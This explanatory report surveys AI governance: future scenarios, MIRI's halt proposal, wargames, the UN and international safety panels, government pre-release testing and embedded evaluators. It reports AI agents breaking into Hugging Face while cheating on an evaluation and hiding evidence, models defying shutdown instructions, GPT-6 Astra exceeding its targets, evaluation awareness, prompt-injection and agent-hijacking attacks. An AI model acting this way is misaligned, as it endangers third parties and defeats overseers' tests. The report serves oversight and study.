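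The last step is to choose early warning signs that officials can use to judge which future they are heading for. The gap between downloadable models and the best private ones is a good candidate, because it is about 18 months in Transformation Economy and has narrowed sharply in Open Frontier. If the gap shrinks, rules aimed at a few large companies are becoming less effective. A sign of Take-Off would be AI doing more and more AI research without the diminishing returns that hold it back in the two middle futures. Officials should decide in advance how to respond to each sign, or they will spend the warning time arguing about it.

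Hobbs and colleagues built their four OECD futures from expert interviews, published research and extrapolated trends. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and nine scales describe what AI can do in each future, from language to robotics. Variants such as "Forgetful AI" cover cases where some abilities lag behind the others. Much of the difference between the futures depends on scaling. The compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and performance has risen with it fairly predictably. Hobbs and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this past pattern will continue. Some experts think that models mostly memorise and interpolate, in which case their performance may plateau. Others cite evidence of at least some real reasoning.

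The British set has no scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even its lowest capability score means AI substantially more capable than in 2026, so a policy tested only on that set is not tested against a future in which strict limits turn out to have been unnecessary. The OECD set does include a stall, in which AI can do tasks that take people hours, but its evidence stops in October 2025. By February 2026, frontier models could complete well-defined software tasks that take a person about 12 hours in about half of attempts, according to measurements that the Government Office for Science cites. Even so, a stall would now begin from a higher level than the OECD scenario assumes.

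Neither set of scenarios gives probabilities. The British authors argue that under deep uncertainty, more data and calculation can't supply them. That is an honest position, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is whether to prepare for a halt. If a halt is worthwhile only in Take-Off, that decision depends on how likely Take-Off is, and the stopping rule in the first section needs at least a rough estimate. Readers who see five futures side by side may also give each a 20% chance, which nobody has argued for.

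### Four strategies, and the case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2000. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out four scenarios on behalf of its Technical Governance Team. The British futures are conditions that a government might have to face. These four are closer to strategies that governments might choose:

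- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it to halt frontier development, possibly for decades.
- **US national project.** The American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light touch.** Companies carry on with little government interference.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

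Barnett and Scher rate each one on four risks:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer a halt mainly because they believe that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system safe goals and that finding out may take decades. If so, it hardly matters whether the US or China wins the race, because the winner's AI would kill everyone. They reject the light touch partly because companies can't protect their models from foreign spies, and partly because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against.

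Mutual sabotage requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. It would also become unstable if training no longer required many thousands of chips, because governments could then fail to notice a project until it was too late.

Barnett and Scher accept that the political will for a halt is missing. For now, they ask for the off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a halt possible later. MIRI has also drafted a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* argues that people who disagree about extinction could still support the off switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

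The ratings are the weakest part of the case. They seem to compare a halt that works with alternatives that may go wrong. The halt's listed drawbacks include "difficult to implement", but this difficulty doesn't seem to raise any of its risk ratings. If half of all attempts at a halt collapsed into mutual sabotage, the risk of war from attempting one would be somewhere between low and high. A halt that some country secretly ignored could be even worse for the countries that obeyed it.

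Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that would change their minds if wrong. The important ones are that a long international halt is politically and technically feasible, that alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) is hard, and that defensive technology won't keep up with attackers. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy will see the halt as an enormous sacrifice for little benefit. One who thinks alignment is hard but that China would never stop may reluctantly favor the national project.

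*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any such project set risk thresholds beyond which work must stop, let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and require a safety case before each new stage. A board with legal authority would approve the main decisions. It is unclear whether a government in the middle of a race would follow these rules.

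### Putting people in the room

In a crisis exercise, people play governments and companies, make decisions under time pressure, and deal with the consequences for the rest of the session. This can reveal behavior that written scenarios leave out, such as leaders bluffing or officials misreading messages.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game that grew out of research at the University of Cambridge, is one of the longest-running exercises on AI. Teams play governments and AI companies and choose what to research on a tree of technologies that leads to transformative AI. They can also negotiate, spy on each other and work on safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements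 but struggled to make them hold. Cybersecurity was critical, and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a single wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It involved the US, China, Japan and the two Koreas, with players commanding forces that included autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to unintended escalation. RAND's later *Infinite Potential* exercises put players in the roles of senior American national security officials. In one of them, Robot Insurgency, the officials face a wave of cyberattacks and have to consider that AI agents outside anyone's control may be responsible. They urgently need to work out who is behind the attacks, because threats that might deter a foreign government are useless against runaway software.

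The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran about 25 exercises while preparing its scenario, *AI 2027*. Each takes around four hours and has roughly a dozen players. Some play the American president, the Chinese leadership or the head of an AI company, and one plays the AI. The other players therefore have to decide how far to trust a system whose goals they can't see, while worrying that a rival may trust its own system more.

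These games are poor evidence about how likely any outcome is. The players are few, usually have an existing interest in AI, and know that nobody will die if they gamble. The designers decide how fast technology advances and what counts as success, so a game that includes a path to transformative AI can't show that such a path exists, and a game that rewards winning the race will produce races. Running many games doesn't fix this. If 43 independent games produced no catastrophe, we could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 7%, but only for this game and this sort of player. The lessons of *Intelligence Rising* also depend on what facilitators noticed and remembered.

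Exercises are good at finding holes in a plan. In a single game, players can discover that none of them knows who can order a data centre to shut down, or that engineers who spot a danger have no way to reach the people in charge. Communication problems like this can be fixed fairly easily. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, delivery times fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

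### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own AI research. By autumn 2027 the company has evidence that its best model is deceiving it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one of the story's two endings, a committee lets the work continue and humanity is eventually wiped out. In the other, the work slows down and people keep control, though very few people hold most of it.

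Unlike the British and OECD scenarios, *AI 2027* makes dated predictions, so people can check them. It predicted that coding agents would solve 85% of the problems in a well-known software test by mid-2025, and the best models solved about 75% that August. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

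In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, this would take about 35 months, so the 35% shortfall delays it only until early 2028. That calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same, and it might not, because the story depends on progress speeding up once AI does the research. The authors also graded their own predictions. The larger problem is that the grades cover 2025, when events were easier to predict than in later parts of the story. Correctly predicting better coding agents is very weak evidence about whether a later model would deceive its makers, or whether a committee would stop it.

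A scenario can be useful without being accurate. A government could test its emergency plans against *AI 2027* even if it gave the story a 5% chance of coming true. It would need much more confidence to use the story's dates as a timetable for restrictions.

### Radical optionality: prepare now, restrict later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, draw a different lesson from this uncertainty. They argue that governments should start building the competence to regulate AI immediately, but put off most restrictions until the need is clear. They think there is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that governments will need years to build that competence.

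Their list includes reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and faster hiring of experts. They also want flexible rules, such as if-then commitments that take effect only when a trigger is met. The "radical" part is that they would spend almost without limit on anything that improves the odds, even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted, as long as it doesn't slow innovation much.

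This approach is a rival to precaution, because Winter and Bullock follow the rule of thumb that new technologies usually turn out well in the long run. They reject treating a new technology as dangerous until somebody proves otherwise. They accept that a small chance of extinction could in theory outweigh large ordinary benefits. But they doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the danger while authoritarian states kept developing AI, and they note that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They consider a treaty against frontier AI a bad idea with no realistic chance in the near future.

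They argue convincingly that rules can become outdated. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Their argument from history is weaker because, like More's case for trial and error, it assumes that people survive their mistakes.

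Whether to wait depends mostly on how reliable the warning will be. Take the first section's training run with a 3% chance of catastrophe, where the expected loss was 0.97 from stopping and 2.97 from continuing. Suppose the government waits for a clear warning, and let *w* be the chance that a dangerous run gives one early enough to stop it. If there are no false alarms, the expected loss from waiting is 2.97 × (1 − *w*), which is smaller than 0.97 only when *w* is above about 67%. Waiting is clearly better at 90%, where the expected loss is about 0.3, but at 50% the loss is almost 1.5 and the government should stop the run now.

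Testing, whistleblowers and skilled officials all raise *w*, which is a strong reason to fund them whether or not one supports a halt. But they can't raise it much if the danger arrives suddenly or a model hides its capabilities. MIRI warns that there may be no alarming accident before the fatal one. Winter and Bullock argue for preparing early because institutions handle exponential trends badly, as they did with the early spread of COVID-19. That is also a reason not to rely on those institutions to notice the danger in time.

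Some critics fear that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits he can't rule this out. He also accepts that people who favour restrictions will think his approach doesn't go far enough, but he expects them to prefer it to the status quo. They probably should, because the off switch and the low-regret preparations in proposals to slow automated AI research need much of the same expertise and information as his approach.

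The two plans differ on the legal power to stop a dangerous system, without which an off switch is useless. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could turn them against its critics or companies it dislikes. Their if-then rules would fill some of the gap, but only for dangers specified in advance. For any other danger, officials could know a great deal about a model and still lack the legal authority to switch it off.

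## International scientific assessment of AI risk

A government that wants other countries to join it in restricting AI has to convince them that the danger is real. Two international groups of experts now assess the evidence for all governments to use, and leave the decisions to them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs one and co-chairs the other.

The governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the International AI Safety Report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a separate body, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027.

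### Who writes the reports

The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it brings, and how to make it safer. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Governments could use their nominees to object to a passage, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content.

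The UN panel grew out of a 2024 proposal by UN advisers for a group modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose his nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to the Inquirer, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models, have two members each, as does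 Germany.

The panel also covers jobs, languages, children's rights and the benefits of AI, but its mandate excludes anything military. It therefore can't assess autonomous weapons or the military advantages that may make states unwilling to slow down.

Members first met in March and had three months to write the preliminary report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The haste shows in small inconsistencies. For example, the summary compares American jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while a later chapter gives what is evidently the same statistic but starts from 1940.

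The panel is supposed to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its report describes some conflicting findings, such as those on employment, but gives little information about disagreements among the members. According to a disclaimer, the text reflects "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell whether all 40 members or only 25 supported a given sentence about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues state more explicitly that experts differ widely about how likely loss of control is.

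The two reports are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Three UN panel members besides Bengio (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel's report also cites that report when describing the evidence dilemma and for some of its claims about deceptive AI and weak independent testing.

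### What they say about the danger

The two reports describe loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The UN panel focuses on whether systems obey, and reports that nobody has reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control. It also reports that models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Both findings can be true because a system can disobey instructions without being able to escape human control.

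The UN panel is more definite about cyberattacks than about any other misuse of AI, and criminals already use AI to help carry them out. In one test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. AI has also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws.

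The panel is much less sure about biological weapons. It thinks AI is lowering the expertise needed to make them, but it can't yet draw confident conclusions about the size of this risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

Neither report finds existing safeguards reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards were improving, but users could still get around some by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps. According to the UN panel, attackers who hid instructions in documents tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data. Once a company lets people download a model, it has almost no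 way to prevent misuse. Both reports warn that a model may recognise a safety test, which makes good results weaker evidence of safety.

The UN report has no standard scale for expressing confidence. The IPCC, by contrast, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, and it rates the strength of the evidence separately. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This could mean a probability of 1% or 50%, which would have very different implications under the stopping rule in the first section. Inventing a precise number would be worse than this vagueness, but the panel could publish the range of its members' estimates.

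Both reports describe the evidence dilemma. The UN panel stresses the danger of waiting too long, while Bengio and colleagues give more weight to the risk that policies based on little evidence will be ineffective or even harmful. The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests harder tests, better ways to examine the inside of a model, monitoring after release, and larger databases of accidents.

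### The climate comparison

Governments created the IPCC in 1988. They nominate its authors, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with scientists present to keep it consistent with the underlying chapters. Approval requires consensus, so a few determined governments can weaken the text. In 2014, for example, governments removed figures that grouped greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income. But consensus also means that even oil-exporting countries have accepted the published summaries, which makes it harder for them to dispute the findings later.

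| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Climate panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government role in choosing people | Nominate advisers | Appoint all 40 members | Nominate authors |
| Government approval of the text | None | None | Line by line for summaries |
| Full assessments | About once a year | Once a year | Every five to nine years |
| Faster publications | Key updates | Thematic briefs | Special reports |

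The AI reports do not need government approval, so they are faster to produce and can be blunter. But governments can disown them more easily, because none has agreed to their contents.

Speed matters more in assessing AI than in assessing climate. The IPCC completed its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023, but the basic physics of warming hardly changed in between. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel's next annual report is due ten months after the first, for a meeting in May 2027. If the trend continues, task length will grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 between the two reports, so even an annual assessment will be badly out of date before the next one appears.

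### Updates between reports

Interim updates are the main remedy. Bengio's team published two "key updates" in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions of the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. It announced its first on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

That brief concerns an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at the company broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for that purpose. The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation and hide the evidence. According to passages quoted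 in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the response all failed.

The UN panel treats neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation. It worries more that the way companies now train agents may give the agents their own goals, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will remain controllable.

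The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This is a lower bar than having no clear way to regain control, so the change in wording alone does not show that the danger had grown since February. On the day the brief came out, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, as The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

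The panel took about two months to assess the incident, which is fast for an international body. To move that quickly, it published the brief as an unedited advance version. It could begin only because the incident had become public. A dangerous capability that developed gradually inside a company, without an accident or a leak, might not prompt a brief.

### Geneva, Washington and Beijing

Governments had five days to read the preliminary report before discussing it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the report's launch, Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's mandate gave it little scope to offer such advice itself.

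According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the Dialogue had a session on the science and four groups of themes. Its rules provide for a presentation of the panel's report, discussion, and a summary by the two co-chairs, who in 2026 were diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. They don't provide for a vote or binding commitments, so the panel's findings informed the discussion but triggered no restrictions. The UN General Assembly asked the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to go a little further by consulting governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Those will feed into a wider review of the UN's digital policy, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel. The panel's future therefore depends on the governments it advises, although its members are not allowed to take instructions from any government.

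The United States objected to the panel when the Assembly appointed its members. An American diplomat, quoted in the Inquirer, said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection was not transparent. The first objection applies more to a future regulator than to a panel with no authority. The second deserves an answer, since a published call for candidates doesn't explain why 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others. The US had supported the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second.

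China has been friendlier to both. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supported creating the UN panel and the Dialogue, and Chinese scientists contributed to the International AI Safety Report. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, included Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. China gives up little by this support, because neither group can restrict a Chinese company. The support is therefore weak evidence that China would accept an assessment recommending that it stop a training run.

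### Can an assessment trigger precaution?

A scientific assessment can't force anyone to act, but a treaty can require governments to respond to it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, requires its members to reconsider their controls at least every four years based on the latest evidence. The original treaty aimed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out.

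Nothing similar exists for AI. On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. According to dpa-AFX, Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". An assessment could then trigger a meeting of states, but it still would not trigger a halt.

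The lack of access to unreleased models is harder to overcome. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, so it can't inspect a model that a company is still developing. According to the UN panel, even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. In the previous section's analysis, waiting for a warning made sense only if a dangerous training run was likely enough to produce one in time. A panel that relies on publications won't see the first sign of danger if it is a private test result.

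Guterres has encouraged AI companies and government testing institutes to work with the panel. But its members come from 37 countries, some of them rivals, and companies won't want to share details of a model's security weaknesses with all of them. The panel may have to rely on summaries from institutes that have access.

The case for keeping science and policy apart rests mainly on credibility. Experts from the US, China, Russia and Iran are more likely to agree on what a model can do than on whether to ban it. A decision to pause also depends on how people value lost medicines, jobs and military security, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments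 that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence, and says that institutions that lose this balance also lose their authority.

The argument against separating scientific assessment from policy advice is that the separation is partly fictional and gives governments an excuse to wait. When scientists decide how much evidence to require before reporting a danger, they are already trading off false alarms against missed dangers. The preliminary report also comes close to giving advice. It describes AI agents as a change that "demands action" and calls a UN-based platform a promising place for companies and governments to talk. A government can also treat the lack of confident conclusions about biological weapons as a reason to wait, although such uncertainty can justify acting under catastrophe-only precaution.

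The IPCC calculates how fast emissions must fall to keep warming below a given limit, but leaves governments to decide how much warming to accept. Once governments had chosen a capability threshold for AI, an international panel could similarly explain what evidence would show that a model had crossed it, and which safeguards had worked against comparable dangers.

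## Government testing across borders, and what tests cannot show

A scientific panel can only summarise tests that others have run. Some of the most important tests come from government institutes with their own engineers, who may get to examine a model before its public release. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Other countries followed, and in 2024 the institutes formed a network.

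### From safety institutes to a measurement network

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member.

Several government AI testing bodies have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. The American body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation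 and Science. The new name describes its work fairly well, since members compare ways of measuring AI and the network has no power to license or ban anything.

In three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, members ran the same tests on the same models and compared results. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a given text. They found that seemingly minor differences in how each team set up a test could change the score.

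Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, which involved every member except the United States. The teams tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the pattern varied with the type of harm. The teams used another AI model to grade the answers, and human reviewers found it more reliable in some languages than in others, so a low safety score in Telugu could mean weak safeguards or inaccurate grading.

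The third exercise, in July 2025, had the same participants and covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software instead of just answering questions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The teams were mainly trying to improve their methods, because an agent's score depends heavily on the test settings. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, so one institute could accurately report 20% and another 89% for the same agent.

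In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice. The guide took a long time given the pace of AI, but much less time than the two decades seismologists spent preparing to monitor a nuclear test ban.

### How a pre-release test works

A test starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign one with both the British and the American institute. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Under such agreements, the company lets government testers use an unreleased model. The testers may ask for a version with some safeguards switched off, because they can't find out what a model can do if it refuses to answer.

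Some dangerous-capability tasks resemble exams. DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got roughly half the questions right. The best scored about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to a published test.

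Cyber tests are more like exercises. In April 2026 the UK institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. The testers began with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year or so earlier. The testers then had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. On average it got through 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

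The simulated network had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended bank. The sample is also small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The UK institute also checks whether models do things nobody asked them to do. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra went beyond its assigned targets and carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%. The institute reported the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra.

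Testers then attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the American institute's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. The testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. They combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI also worked with the institutes to test its safeguards against biological misuse.

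Finally, the institute reports its findings to the company and may publish some of them. A testing agreement gives the institute no veto, so the company decides what to do next. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, says that safety testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A government that wants to block a model that fails needs a separate legal power.

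The voluntary system has advantages. Companies have a reason to cooperate when testers find flaws that the companies can fix, and government experts may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company doesn't. But a company can withdraw its cooperation, and it has the strongest reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An institute that tests a finished model sees little of how the company trained it or uses it internally. An embedded evaluator, an independent expert who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, can read training records and question staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

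Outsiders had already reviewed some of Anthropic's safety claims. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI agents can do, reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a different Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about overall risk. A reviewer that depends on a company for access can evidently still criticise it in public, but METR could not make Anthropic act on the criticism.

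Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

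METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, is better. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space, and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't block METR's publications, but it can ask for cuts in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission to publish.

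Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He is right that six people can't read everything. When METR and another group investigated the Hugging Face breach, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

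OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, with a different job for each:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; can speak freely only with approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards | One run; the scope of a second assessment is still under discussion |
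| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is useful work, but it falls well short of the pledge. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much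 of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Some limits are reasonable, since a company has trade secrets and a leaked model could be dangerous. Apollo's terms protect its independence to some extent. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. But if Apollo learns something important in a conversation with an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

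ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord. The accord, which six companies signed in September, calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator, a lower standard that OpenAI may well have met.

### What a good result can miss

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative about other conditions. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that the problem is worse for systems of many agents than for a single model, because more things can vary.

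The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both warned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, Astra also wrote down much less of it. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report also raised evaluation awareness as a concern, according to PulseAugur, an automated news digest.

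Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one fails it 80% of the time unless it detects that it is being tested, in which case it behaves well and passes. If the dangerous model never detects the test, a pass reduces the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%. If it detects the test half the time, a pass reduces the probability only to about 6%. If it always detects the test, the probability stays at 10% and a pass provides no information. Repeating the test helps if detection happens by chance, but much less if the model reliably detects the tests that matter most.

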